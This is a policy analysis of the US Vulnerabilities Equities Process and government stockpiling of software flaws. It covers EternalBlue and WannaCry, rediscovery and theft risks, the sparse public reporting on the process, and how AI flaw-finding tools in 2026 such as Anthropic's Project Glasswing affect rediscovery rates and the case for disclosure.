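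EternalBlue played a smaller part in NotPetya than in WannaCry. NotPetya also stole login details from infected machines and used them to enter others, which works even on fully updated computers. Ledgett (2017) wrote in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* that most of the damage came from stolen credentials and not from an exploit, but he gave no figures. If he is right, Maersk's $300 million loss is a poor measure of the harm the NSA's secrecy caused.

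### Smith against stockpiling, and Ledgett's reply

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, responded to WannaCry within two days in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. He argued that the attack showed why it was a problem for governments to stockpile vulnerabilities. Earlier that year, WikiLeaks had published material on flaws held by the CIA, and criminals were now using one stolen from the NSA. He compared the NSA theft to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". Microsoft had already called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", and Smith repeated its demand that governments report vulnerabilities to vendors "rather than stockpile, sell, or exploit them".

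Smith had an interest in directing attention to the NSA, since Microsoft had written the faulty code. But he accepted that technology companies had the "first responsibility" for security and acknowledged that many computers were still vulnerable two months after the patch. He called security a responsibility that companies share with their customers.

Ledgett replied in August. He had been the NSA's deputy director for much of the period in which it reportedly used EternalBlue, so he had an interest too. He made four main points:

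- Microsoft had fixed or replaced the vulnerable software before the attacks, and the victims had not updated.
- The attackers had goals of their own and would have used other flaws if they had not had these.
- Disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament", as Joyce also argued when the charter came out that November.
- The Tomahawk comparison put all the blame on the government, when the software industry had built the warhead and its customers the rocket motor.

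The first point is accurate but incomplete. The auditors found that every NHS organisation infected by WannaCry was running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but the health department had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on them. Even without the patch, trusts could have protected themselves by managing their internet firewalls.

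Ledgett's claim that WannaCry exploited Windows XP, an obsolete version, was weaker. *Rick Ledgett's Straw Malware* (2017), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, criticised it, and the British evidence supports the criticism. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and only about 5 per cent of the health service's computers and equipment ran XP. The typical victim was therefore a hospital that was two months late in updating supported software.

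The same blog accused Ledgett of treating his opponents as absolutists who wanted the government to disclose everything. This is only partly fair, since Smith's demand had no exceptions. But someone could agree with Ledgett that Smith's rule would amount to unilateral disarmament and still think five years was too long for the NSA to keep this particular flaw secret, leaving almost every office network in the world open to attack.

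### If Microsoft had known in 2012

If the NSA had told Microsoft in the spring of 2012 and Microsoft had released a patch that summer, users would have had almost five years to install it before WannaCry, instead of 59 days. The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities?* argues that the extra time would have protected substantially more people. Microsoft still supported Windows XP in 2012, so the patch would also have covered hospital machines that had no fix available in March 2017. Engadget noted that the flaws also affected Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016. Microsoft released both products well after 2012 and could have removed the flaws before release.

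The NHS's experience gives a rough idea of how much difference a few years can make. In 2014 the government told trusts to make firm plans to stop using XP. Three years later, about 5 per cent of the health service's equipment still ran it, partly because some medical devices, such as MRI scanners, had XP built in and hospitals could not update them themselves. Installing a patch is usually much easier than replacing an operating system, so the share of machines without a five-year-old patch would probably have been even smaller. In contrast, two days into the WannaCry emergency, only 44 per cent of family doctors' practices had applied the necessary patches.

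Ledgett's claim that the attackers would have found another way in is hard to test, but the Shadow Brokers' leak offers some evidence. According to Microsoft, other tools published with EternalBlue used flaws it had already patched years earlier, including EclipsedWing's in 2008 and others in 2009, 2010 and 2014. WannaCry's makers had all of these tools available but chose EternalBlue, whose patch was two months old. The older tools may have had other drawbacks, such as working on fewer versions of Windows, but the choice suggests that an exploit loses much of its value to criminals once its patch has been out for several years. If Microsoft had patched EternalBlue's flaw in 2012, EternalBlue would have been one of those older tools by 2017.

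Earlier disclosure would have had drawbacks. Attackers could have studied the 2012 patch and built their own exploit, which might have caused a smaller outbreak in 2012 or 2013. The NSA would have lost much of an intelligence source that its staff considered extraordinary, and outsiders cannot know what that source prevented. The benefit against NotPetya would also have been limited, because the stolen passwords would have worked just as well on patched machines.

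The NSA could also have used the flaw for a limited time and then disclosed it, an option Daniel raised in one of his nine questions in 2014. If it had told Microsoft when the White House restarted the equities process that spring, it would already have had at least two years of intelligence from EternalBlue, and users would have had about three years to update. Instead, the agency reportedly warned Microsoft only after the theft. Criticizing this delay seems stronger than Smith's criticism, because one can object to how long the NSA waited while accepting that it had good reason to use the flaw.

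That late warning still helped a great deal. Bossert said that Microsoft's actions before the attack "spared many U.S. targets". If the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue without notice, WannaCry's makers could have attacked every Windows network that accepted SMB requests, including those of careful users. Critics quoted in the Daily Herald report asked what would have happened if the leak had come in 2014, before the US military and others had replaced much of their most vulnerable software.

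### Rediscovery, theft and slow patching

Part of the disagreement between Smith and Ledgett comes from treating three separate risks as one. These are rediscovery, theft of the knowledge or the finished exploit from the agency that holds it, and slow patching, which leaves people exposed after a fix exists.

EternalBlue is mainly a case of theft followed by slow patching. The reported account gives no sign that anyone else found the flaw independently while the NSA was using it, although a rival service that had found it would have kept quiet. Officials who judged in 2012 that the flaw was hard to find may have been right, but that would not have prevented the theft. This is a serious problem for the "nobody but us" argument, which depends on other countries lacking the skill or the computers to exploit a weakness, because someone who steals a working exploit needs neither.

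The former employee worried that a target might notice the exploit. A capable defender may also record it and work out how it operates, because an agency has to send its exploit to the computers it attacks. Frequent use therefore makes a flaw easier for others to acquire, even if the agency's own storage is perfectly secure.

Counting the risk of theft can change the decision on whether to disclose a flaw. In the router example, a quarter of the four million routers would never receive a patch, so disclosure was better for defence if the chance of someone else learning of the flaw was above 25 per cent. Suppose officials put the chance of rediscovery at 15 per cent and therefore favour secrecy. If there is also an independent 15 per cent chance of theft, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − (0.85 × 0.85), or about 28 per cent, which makes disclosure the safer choice. These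 percentages are invented, but a board that considers only rediscovery can reach the wrong answer in this way.

Theft is also more likely than rediscovery to expose many flaws at once. A researcher usually rediscovers one bug at a time, whereas Martin allegedly took almost all of the NSA's library of hacking tools. MS17-010 alone fixed the flaws behind four of the leaked exploits. Each flaw an agency retains therefore makes a single theft more damaging, and officials will miss this if they assess flaws one at a time.

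Better security at the agency would reduce this risk without giving up any intelligence. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director from 2005 to 2014, told the Post that the agency had "got to do a better job" of protecting its tools. Ledgett wrote that those who retain flaws must "adequately safeguard them", which the NSA had apparently failed to do. The Cipher Brief's *Intel agencies that see something should say something* recommends a review of how agencies guard zero-day vulnerabilities, and adds that the equities process would itself be an attractive target because it brings together information from several agencies. Wider review makes it harder for one agency to favour its own interests, but also increases the number of people and computers that hold the secret.

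Ledgett treated slow patching as a reason not to blame the NSA, but it can equally be a reason to disclose early. The NSA also defends networks, so it knew that large organisations take months or years to update. An agency that warns the vendor only after a theft is relying on users to patch faster than they normally do.

### Theft under Annex B, and whether anyone reviewed EternalBlue

Annex B of the 2017 charter has agencies consider how likely threat actors are to "discover or acquire knowledge" of a vulnerability. "Discover" refers to rediscovery. "Acquire," in its ordinary sense, includes buying a flaw from a broker, capturing an exploit in use, or stealing it from the NSA, so an official could bring up the risk of theft under this question.

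But the question does not require anyone to raise the risk of theft. None of the Annex B considerations covers how securely the agency stores its exploits, how many contractors can copy them or how often its staff use them. The agency that wants to retain the flaw knows most about its own security, but a frank answer might embarrass it, and the other board members could hardly check what it told them. Officials might also leave theft out because the risk seems to apply equally to everything in the same storage system, and so does not help them choose between flaws. The risk still matters because it makes keeping any flaw more dangerous than it looks. Officials would find it harder to skip a question about each agency's recent security breaches.

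It is not publicly known whether EternalBlue ever went through the equities process. The former employees described a discussion among officials, but it could have taken place entirely inside the NSA, which had its own procedure for such decisions. The Daily Herald report mentions the interagency process that the White House restarted in 2014 but does not say that anyone submitted this flaw to it. Techdirt's commentary *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit Long Before It Was Leaked* (2017) suggests that the NSA turned to the process only when it could no longer prevent the leak, but this is an inference from the order of events.

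The 2010 policy does not settle the question either, because it exempted flaws discovered before 16 February of that year, and "more than five years" before May 2017 could fall on either side of that date. The NSA should have submitted the flaw if it found it in 2011, but had no obligation to if it found it in January 2010. Agencies seem to have made little use of the process in 2011, so the NSA may not have submitted the flaw even if it was required to.

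## The published record and the charge of bias toward retention

The US government has apparently published figures on the equities process for only one year, fiscal year 2023, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023. They appear in a one-page document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public that year. Of these, 29 were initial submissions and 10 were "reconsiderations that originated in prior years". The office could not say how many of them the vendors had since patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

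### Thirty-nine disclosures and no rate

Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the board had voted at least once before to keep the ten reconsidered flaws secret. These ten, about a quarter of the year's disclosures, are the best public evidence that the charter's annual reassessment sometimes changes the outcome. The government has not made public how long it had held them or why it disclosed them. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who has advised the government, pointed out that at every earlier review officials must have decided that the risk had not grown enough for them to stop using the flaws. Perhaps someone else had begun to exploit them by 2023, in which case the details would help outsiders estimate how often rediscovery happens. Or perhaps the targets had moved to other software, so the agencies lost nothing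 by disclosing the flaws.

The 39 disclosures do not show how open the process is, because calculating a disclosure rate also requires the number of flaws that agencies submitted. Twenty-nine of the 39 were initial submissions, and the following examples ignore cases still undecided at the end of the year. If agencies submitted 32 new flaws, they disclosed 91 per cent of them and kept three. Since they also released ten older ones, the government's stock of reviewed flaws would have shrunk by at least seven. If agencies submitted 290 new flaws, they disclosed 10 per cent and kept 261, and the stock could have grown by as many as 251. The published figures are consistent with both examples. Neither example includes flaws that agencies excluded from review, and the government has not published a count of those.

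The missing patch figure is a serious gap because telling a vendor about a vulnerability protects nobody until the vendor ships a fix. The charter requires agencies to follow up with vendors, so somebody should know what happened to each of the 39 vulnerabilities. Checking would not take long, because vendors usually announce their patches. Agencies may be following up without keeping a tally, or they may not be following up consistently.

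### What the law requires

A December 2019 law, now in the U.S. Code, requires the Director of National Intelligence to send the congressional intelligence committees a classified report every year. The report must give the number of vulnerabilities that agencies submitted for review, the number disclosed to each vendor or to the public, and the number excluded from review, by category. An unclassified appendix must give the total number of vulnerabilities disclosed and how many of those the government knows vendors have patched. In March 2022, Congress added a requirement to publish the appendix.

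The committees can therefore work out a disclosure rate, but the public cannot, even if the director complies fully with the law. The classified report does not have to state how many flaws the government holds in total or how long it has held them. A committee could estimate the total by adding up each year's difference between submissions and disclosures, but it would also need to know how many retained flaws vendors had since found or removed by accident.

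Compliance has been poor. Zetter writes that the office should have produced public appendices going back to 2018, but had made only the 2023 one available. Senator Ron Wyden published it after receiving it in the last weeks of the Biden administration. No appendix for a later year seems to have come out. The law lets the director skip a report if Congress has already received the same information in the process's own annual report, but the director must tell the committees so in writing. This exception might explain some of the missing years.

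### The NSA's 91 per cent

Before these figures, the government offered only percentages. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review, counting only products made or used in the United States. Vendors had fixed some of the remaining 9 per cent before the NSA notified them, and the agency had withheld the others for national security reasons. Officials later claimed a rate of more than 90 per cent for the whole equities process, again without giving the underlying numbers.

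The NSA's claim may well be accurate, but it leaves out when the agency disclosed each flaw, so it may show little about the risk the agency created. Reuters reported in 2015, citing current and former officials, that the NSA often used flaws for its own operations before telling the vendor. A flaw counts as disclosed even if the agency exploits it for five years before reporting it. If the accounts of the NSA's warning to Microsoft are right, EternalBlue could also count among the 91 per cent.

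A percentage also gives every flaw the same weight. An agency could disclose 91 minor bugs in obscure programs, keep nine that give access to almost any office network, and report the same rate as an agency that disclosed 91 serious flaws and kept nine minor ones. The word "historically" covers years when other agencies had little say. Daniel told Zetter that only the NSA reviewed flaws between 2010 and 2013. It followed the policy internally, but its decisions did not reach the National Security Council.

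The 2023 figures include 39 disclosures but not the number of retentions. Estimating that number from the NSA's older 91 per cent disclosure rate means assuming that the rate held across the government in 2023, which critics dispute. On that assumption, the 39 disclosures would imply about 43 decisions and four retentions. That would be consistent with Healey's 2016 estimate that the government's whole stock was probably in the dozens, not the hundreds.

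### The NSA's role and the balance of the board

Critics object to the NSA serving as executive secretariat because the agency has much to lose from disclosure. Defenders can answer that the role itself carries no vote, and that the NSA employs many of the people who understand the flaws best. The agency also does not always want to keep the flaws it finds secret. Daniel and Healey write that some were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the vendor.

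The secretariat's record-keeping deserves more concern than its other duties. A biased secretariat could not outvote anyone, but how it keeps records limits what Congress and later officials can learn. The government could give the record-keeping and the annual report to the Office of Management and Budget, which has no hacking operations, and leave the NSA to organise the technical discussions. One drawback is that a second agency would then have to guard a list of the government's most sensitive flaws.

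The board is less lopsided than the criticism implies. Four of its ten members have an obvious operational interest in keeping flaws secret: the Defense Department, the Justice Department, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Homeland Security has interests on both sides. If each member had one vote and a majority decided, the four would need two more votes. They might often get them, because the State Department relies on intelligence for negotiations and the Treasury relies on it for sanctions, and a department with few technical staff may defer to the agency that found the flaw.

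Nobody on the board has the job of representing the public, which civil liberties groups complained about when the 2010 policy came out. Joyce answered this sort of complaint in a November 2017 blog post. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he argued that some flaws are needed against "extremely capable actors" whose activities might otherwise go unnoticed, and he called weighing risks against benefits "a vital responsibility of the Federal Government". This explains why the government should make the decision, but it is not much of a reason to exclude an independent member with a security clearance, who could see the same evidence and keep the same secrets.

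Giving vendors a seat might help less than hoped. Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, says that even Microsoft finds it hard to gauge the risk from many flaws. It may know how many of its direct customers run a piece of code, but it can't count the medical devices and bank machines that other companies build with that code. She concludes that the government can hardly do better. If so, the board's estimates of public harm are rough whoever attends, while the agency that wants to use a flaw can usually describe the benefits in detail. Even a fair-minded board could therefore lean toward retention.

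A few more numbers could settle whether the board does lean toward retention. An aide to Wyden complained to Zetter that the public cannot see how many decisions are unanimous, how many involve offensive agencies outvoting defensive ones, or how many follow an appeal. Yearly totals of these would not identify any flaw or target, and they would test the charge of bias much better than a count of disclosures does. If nearly every decision were unanimous, for example, the board's make-up would matter less than critics think, and attention could shift to which flaws the board gets to see.

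### Exceptions and purchased flaws

Critics suspect that the charter's classified annex might exempt more flaws than the process reviews. The government answers that secrecy about the exempt categories protects allies and methods, and that Congress provides a check, since the intelligence committees should receive the number of exclusions in each category every year. Wyden's office does not think the classified reports give the committees enough information to oversee the process properly. At a minimum, the government could publish one total for all exclusions. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from a yearly total of 15 or 150, but the public would learn whether the board handles most of the flaws or only a minority.

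The exception for non-disclosure agreements is the hardest to defend on security grounds. Zetter explains that a seller would want such an agreement if the sale is not exclusive and it hopes to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exception therefore covers flaws that someone outside the government knows about and may be selling to other governments.

The usual reply is that a broker who expected the US government to report its purchases would stop selling to it. The broker would sell the flaw elsewhere, so the vendor would be no better informed, and the United States would lose both the use of the flaw and the warning that it exists. This argument is strong for a single purchase but weaker over many, because American money helps to keep brokers in business and pays researchers to bring flaws to them instead of to vendors. An agency could also pay more for exclusive rights, including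 the right to disclose later. This would cost taxpayers money, but the price would show how much the agency wanted the flaw.

Congress has shown some interest in the trade in vulnerabilities. A separate provision of the U.S. Code requires annual reports through 2026 on certain vulnerabilities that the intelligence agencies buy and on the foreign companies that supply them. This requirement will end soon unless Congress extends it.

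### A policy without a statute

The reporting duty is the only part of the equities process that Congress has put into law. The rest is policy, so a president can change the default or the board's membership without a vote in Congress. But each intelligence agency must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days if it significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit. Healey told Zetter that the Trump administration could decide the government was disclosing too much, and that he could "easily imagine" a new default of keeping flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them.

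On 17 May 2017, five days after WannaCry struck, a bipartisan group led by Senators Brian Schatz and Ron Johnson introduced the PATCH Act (Protecting our Ability to Counter Hacking) to establish the review board by statute. The bill would have made the Secretary of Homeland Security the board's chair and required regular reports to Congress, but neither chamber voted on it. The charter that the White House published that November probably relieved some of the pressure for legislation, since it met the demand for openness without giving Congress any control.

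It is reasonable to argue for leaving the process as policy, because officials can revise a charter in months, while a statute written in 2017 might have locked in procedures suited to the number of flaws people were finding then. A statute may also achieve little, since the intelligence director's office has largely failed to publish what the existing law requires. Still, the 2023 figures would probably not exist without that law, as no administration had volunteered a count in the nine years after the process became public. A short statute that set the default and the reporting duties, but left the timetable to the executive, would address Healey's concern with a modest loss of flexibility.

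GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published its own equities process in November 2018. Like the American charter, it starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest and provides for regular review of retained flaws. GCHQ runs most of the process itself, but the head of its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, chairs the senior committee, and since 2022 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge independent of the agency, has overseen the process. The American process has no comparable outside overseer. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, a company that provides network products in China must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, usually well before a patch is ready. The rules also bar researchers from giving unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.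 The Chinese state can thus learn of many flaws without finding or buying them, and it has published no procedure for deciding whether its intelligence services may use them.

### Do critics misunderstand how agencies use flaws?

In a 2016 Lawfare article defending the equities process, Dave Aitel, a security researcher and former NSA employee, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, argued that critics had misunderstood its purpose and how intelligence agencies use vulnerabilities. They also argued that a strong preference for disclosure could do real damage to national security.

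The word "stockpile" is misleading because the flaws an agency holds are not interchangeable, and an agency that gave up nine in ten might not manage with the rest. An operation needs flaws that fit the target's own phone or server, and often several that work in sequence. One flaw might let a spy take control of the web browser, and a second might be needed to get from the browser into the rest of the phone. If the agency has to disclose the second, the first may be useless, and the agency cannot count on finding a replacement in time. Disclosure can also expose old operations, because a foreign service that has stored its network traffic can search it for signs of the newly published flaw.

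These points count against judging the process by its disclosure rate. A rate of 91 per cent might be too high if it includes flaws that important operations depended on. The points are weaker reasons for keeping other agencies out of the decision, since the NSA can explain to the board how one flaw depends on another, and Annex B already covers operational value. The point about old operations also implies that the case for secrecy grows stronger the more an agency uses a flaw, because disclosure would expose more. Yet heavy use also gives targets more chances to notice and copy the exploit. If officials had followed this reasoning with EternalBlue, they would have become less willing to tell Microsoft as the danger grew.

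### Two estimates of rediscovery

Much of the argument depends on how often someone else finds a flaw that the government is keeping secret. Two studies published in 2017 produced very different estimates of this rate.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, used data on about 200 zero-day vulnerabilities that a private group had found and turned into exploits between 2002 and 2016. RAND is a think tank with long-standing ties to the US military. The researchers checked which flaws had become public and how long that had taken. Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power* reported that 40 per cent were still not public when the study came out. CyberScoop reported that, for a given stock of flaws, others had discovered about 5.7 per cent after a year. The share was 0.87 per cent after 90 days and 40 per cent after 14 years, the longest period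 the data allowed.

The average flaw in the collection survived for 6.9 years, but according to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter lasted a decade or longer and another quarter less than 18 months. Severe flaws did not disappear sooner than minor ones, and neither did flaws in more widely available programs. This makes it hard for a board to judge from a flaw's description how long it will stay secret. A short lifespan does not always mean rediscovery, because a new version of the software can remove a flaw by accident.

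In *Taking Stock*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. They counted how often separate people had reported the same vulnerability, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent are discovered independently at least twice within a year. For Android, the share was about 14 per cent within 60 days.

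The gap is large, but the two teams were counting different events in different kinds of flaw. RAND's flaws came from professionals who wanted exploits that would last, and so had good reason to choose bugs that others would miss. The Harvard flaws came from products that many people search at the same time, often with the same tools and for cash rewards, so two people are likely to find the same mistake soon after a programmer makes it. The Harvard team could also count a private report to the vendor as a second discovery, while RAND could count one only if the flaw became public. In conference slides, Ablon defined the collision rate as the percentage of vulnerabilities "independently discovered and disclosed" in a given period.

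Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that under that definition RAND measured how often flaws become public, while the government's critics worry about foreign agencies that discover them in secret. A rival service that found one of the 200 flaws and kept quiet would not appear in the figures. But many of the rediscoveries that do appear were probably harmless, since someone who publishes a flaw or reports it to the vendor usually helps to get it fixed. The true rate of hostile rediscovery could therefore be higher or lower than 5.7 per cent. Lawfare also warned that the collection was small and might be untypical, for example if its owners were unusually good at picking durable flaws.

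Some people in the exploit trade thought the vulnerability lifespans RAND reported were improbably long. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quoted Brown, an executive at the exploit seller Exodus, who put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. He said patching and disclosure had become much more common over the previous five years or so. Exodus benefits if customers expect to replace exploits often, but the trend he described is a fair objection to data that go back to 2002.

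RAND's collection is probably the closer match for flaws that an intelligence agency has chosen and developed into exploits. The Harvard rate seems a better guide for a newly introduced bug in a popular browser or phone. Both studies may now be out of date, since *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published each month doubled between January and August 2026.

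### Small annual rates over several years

Agencies can keep flaws for years, so the chance of rediscovery can rise above the annual rate of 5.7 per cent. If the annual chance stays constant at *r*, the chance that nobody else finds a flaw for *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*, so the chance that someone does is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table applies this formula to RAND's rate and both ends of the Harvard range.

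| Years kept secret | 5.7% a year | 15% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | 11% | 28% | 36% |
| 5 | 25% | 56% | 67% |
| 10 | 44% | 80% | 89% |

The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for five years. The chance that someone else would find the flaw in that time would have been about one in four at RAND's annual rate, and better than even at 15 per cent a year. For the router, disclosure became the better choice for defence once the chance of rediscovery reached 25 per cent. That would take almost five years at RAND's rate and less than two at 15 per cent.

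The formula is approximate because the annual rate changes over time. At 5.7 per cent a year, it predicts that others will have found 56 per cent of flaws after 14 years, whereas RAND observed 40 per cent. Other people probably find the easy flaws early, leaving the harder ones. This would also make the long-run figures in the Harvard columns too high, perhaps by a good deal, since that study measured rediscovery over months, not decades. The error matters much less over the first year or two, which is the period the board has to judge at each annual review.

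### A rule for keeping a flaw secret

These rates can feed into a simple rule. An agency should retain a flaw only while

*V* > *P* × *H* × *S*

Here *V* is the value of using the flaw over the coming year, and *P* is the chance that someone else rediscovers or steals it in that time. *H* is the harm they would then do, and *S* is the share of that harm a patch would prevent.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a web browser that updates itself automatically has a flaw that criminals could use to do $200 million of damage, and that a patch would prevent 90 per cent of that, or $180 million. The chance of theft is 3 per cent a year. With RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent, the chance that the flaw is stolen or rediscovered within a year is 1 − (0.943 × 0.97), or about 8.5 per cent, which gives an expected loss of about $15 million. With the Harvard team's rate of 15 per cent, that chance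 rises to about 18 per cent and the expected loss to about $32 million. If the intelligence is worth $20 million a year, the agency should keep the flaw if RAND is right and disclose it if the Harvard team is, so two officials who agreed about everything else could vote differently because they had read different studies.

How much disclosure protects users (*S*) depends on how early the vendor learns of the vulnerability, since users need time to install a patch, as EternalBlue showed. But if hardly anyone would ever install the patch, *S* is close to zero.

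The rule omits the harm that disclosure can do once attackers study the patch. That harm is small for a browser that updates itself, but for the router it could reverse the answer. The rule also leaves out the effect on vendors' and allies' trust in the government if the secret comes out, and the exposure of past operations, which worries defenders of retention. It treats every rediscovery as hostile, which overstates the danger when the second finder is a researcher who reports the flaw.

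Averages also don't show whether losses are small and steady or rare and disastrous. A 3 per cent annual chance of theft for each of 50 flaws could mean that one or two are stolen separately in a typical year. It could equally mean that nothing is stolen in most years, but someone occasionally takes all 50 at once. The expected number of stolen flaws is the same, but the single large theft would do much more harm to hospitals and businesses because nobody can patch everything in the same month.

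*V* is also hard to quantify. Intelligence that prevents a bombing has no market price, and the agency that supplies the estimate is usually the one that wants to keep the flaw. The board could ask for the estimate in writing before it votes, then compare it at the annual review with what the flaw produced. After a few years, the board would know which agencies tend to exaggerate.

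## Software flaws found by AI in 2026

RAND and the Harvard team measured rediscovery when people did most of the searching for flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws much faster than people do. The programme, Project Glasswing, started with about 50 partners whose software supports much of the internet and other essential services. Anthropic did not release the model to the public at that point. It expected other companies to build similar models soon, and wanted the partners to repair their code before attackers had one.

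### What Mythos Preview found

*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity after about a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These flaws are in ordinary software, not in Mythos Preview itself.

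Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed that 90.6 per cent were real but agreed with the severity rating in only 62.4 per cent of cases, because the model fairly often rated flaws too severely.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, found that only one of five flaws reported from Mythos was real, according to *Policy Pulse*. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the Harvard study, called the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details. If he is right about other models, the argument for keeping flaws secret is weaker,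 because anyone using those models could find the same flaws.

### Reports and patches

Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May, and the maintainers had patched 75, according to totals preserved on the open-source security site Openwall (2026). The 2 November figures on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard cover flaws of every severity (Anthropic, 2026).

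| Flaws counted | Reported | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and critical, 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All severities, 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| All severities, 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched roughly doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Between the two dates, total reports from Anthropic rose by about 650 a month and total patches by about 100. The comparison is approximate because the November figures cover several Claude models and because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company had just removed many duplicates from its count. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check, so some of the unpatched flaws may not be real.

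In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before publication, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded, with several asking Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The first reason now explains much less. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, more than 900 of those flaws would still have had no known patch in November, unless Anthropic had removed many as duplicates or errors.

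Companies that repair their own code seem to manage better. In three weeks, customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic said this was largely because they did not have to go through volunteer maintainers.

### More people finding the same flaw

PHP, a programming language reportedly used by about 70 per cent of websites, provided a case of rediscovery in October 2026, when two security groups found the same pair of critical flaws, Calif with OpenAI's models and Google's Wiz with in-house ones. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, people had raised the possibility of such an attack on PHP as early as 2004, but researchers could not produce one that worked. An official who had found these flaws earlier might have thought them safe to keep secret because they had stayed hidden for so long. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*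 reports that both groups belonged to a consortium led by OpenAI, so they may have found the same flaws partly because they shared a choice of target.

Other cases occurred earlier in the year. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, reported a flaw in an online shop in April and learned he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He asked how many others had found it without reporting it. In another case, a researcher had agreed with several Linux distributors to keep a flaw private for five days, but others who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

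Anthropic has also reported flaws that others had already found. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found that the security firm AISLE had discovered and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. In another analysis, VulnCheck counted 18 published Anthropic findings that already had patches when Anthropic sent its reports. The maintainers may have noticed some of these flaws themselves, which would also count as rediscovery.

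In November, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, announced shorter disclosure windows, partly because of rediscovery. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic will cut its window from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest. Project Zero will move from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic wrote that it was seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" but did not give the rate in that statement.

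Any new rediscovery rate is therefore an assumption. Suppose five groups outside the US government search the same program every year, and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. If their chances are independent, the annual rediscovery rate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Over five years, the chance that at least one group finds the flaw is about 93 per cent, compared with 25 per cent at RAND's rate and 56 per cent at Harvard's lower rate.

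Groups that use similar models will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so their chances are not independent. If all five always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one searcher, and the annual rate would be 10 per cent and the five-year rate 41 per cent. The five-year rate for popular software could easily lie between 41 and 93 per cent, but nobody has measured it.

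AI could also sometimes make two groups less likely to find the same flaw, as when a program contains thousands of flaws and each group finds only a few. Once maintainers have patched everything the current models can find, the remaining flaws may stay hidden for years. But Anthropic's removal of duplicates shows that its searches often found the same bugs, which suggests that the flaws models find are not a random sample.

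If the router flaw's chance of rediscovery is 41 per cent a year, as assumed, it would reach the 25 per cent threshold for disclosure in about six and a half months. The board's annual review could therefore come almost half a year after that point. Reviewing the flaw every three months would limit the chance of rediscovery between reviews to about 12 per cent.

### What slow patching does to the case for disclosure

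A higher rediscovery rate makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret, but disclosing it helps less if patching is slow. The browser flaw in the previous section shows both effects. At the assumed rediscovery rate, with every other figure unchanged, disclosing the flaw would avoid an expected loss of about $77 million, while keeping it secret would provide intelligence worth $20 million a year. The board should therefore disclose it, although keeping it secret was the better choice at RAND's rate.

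Suppose the same flaw is in an open-source library with two volunteer maintainers and thousands of users who rarely update. If a patch would prevent only 20 per cent of the harm, instead of 90 per cent, disclosure would reduce the expected loss by about $17 million. That is less than the intelligence is worth, so the rule favours retention even though someone else will quite probably find the flaw.

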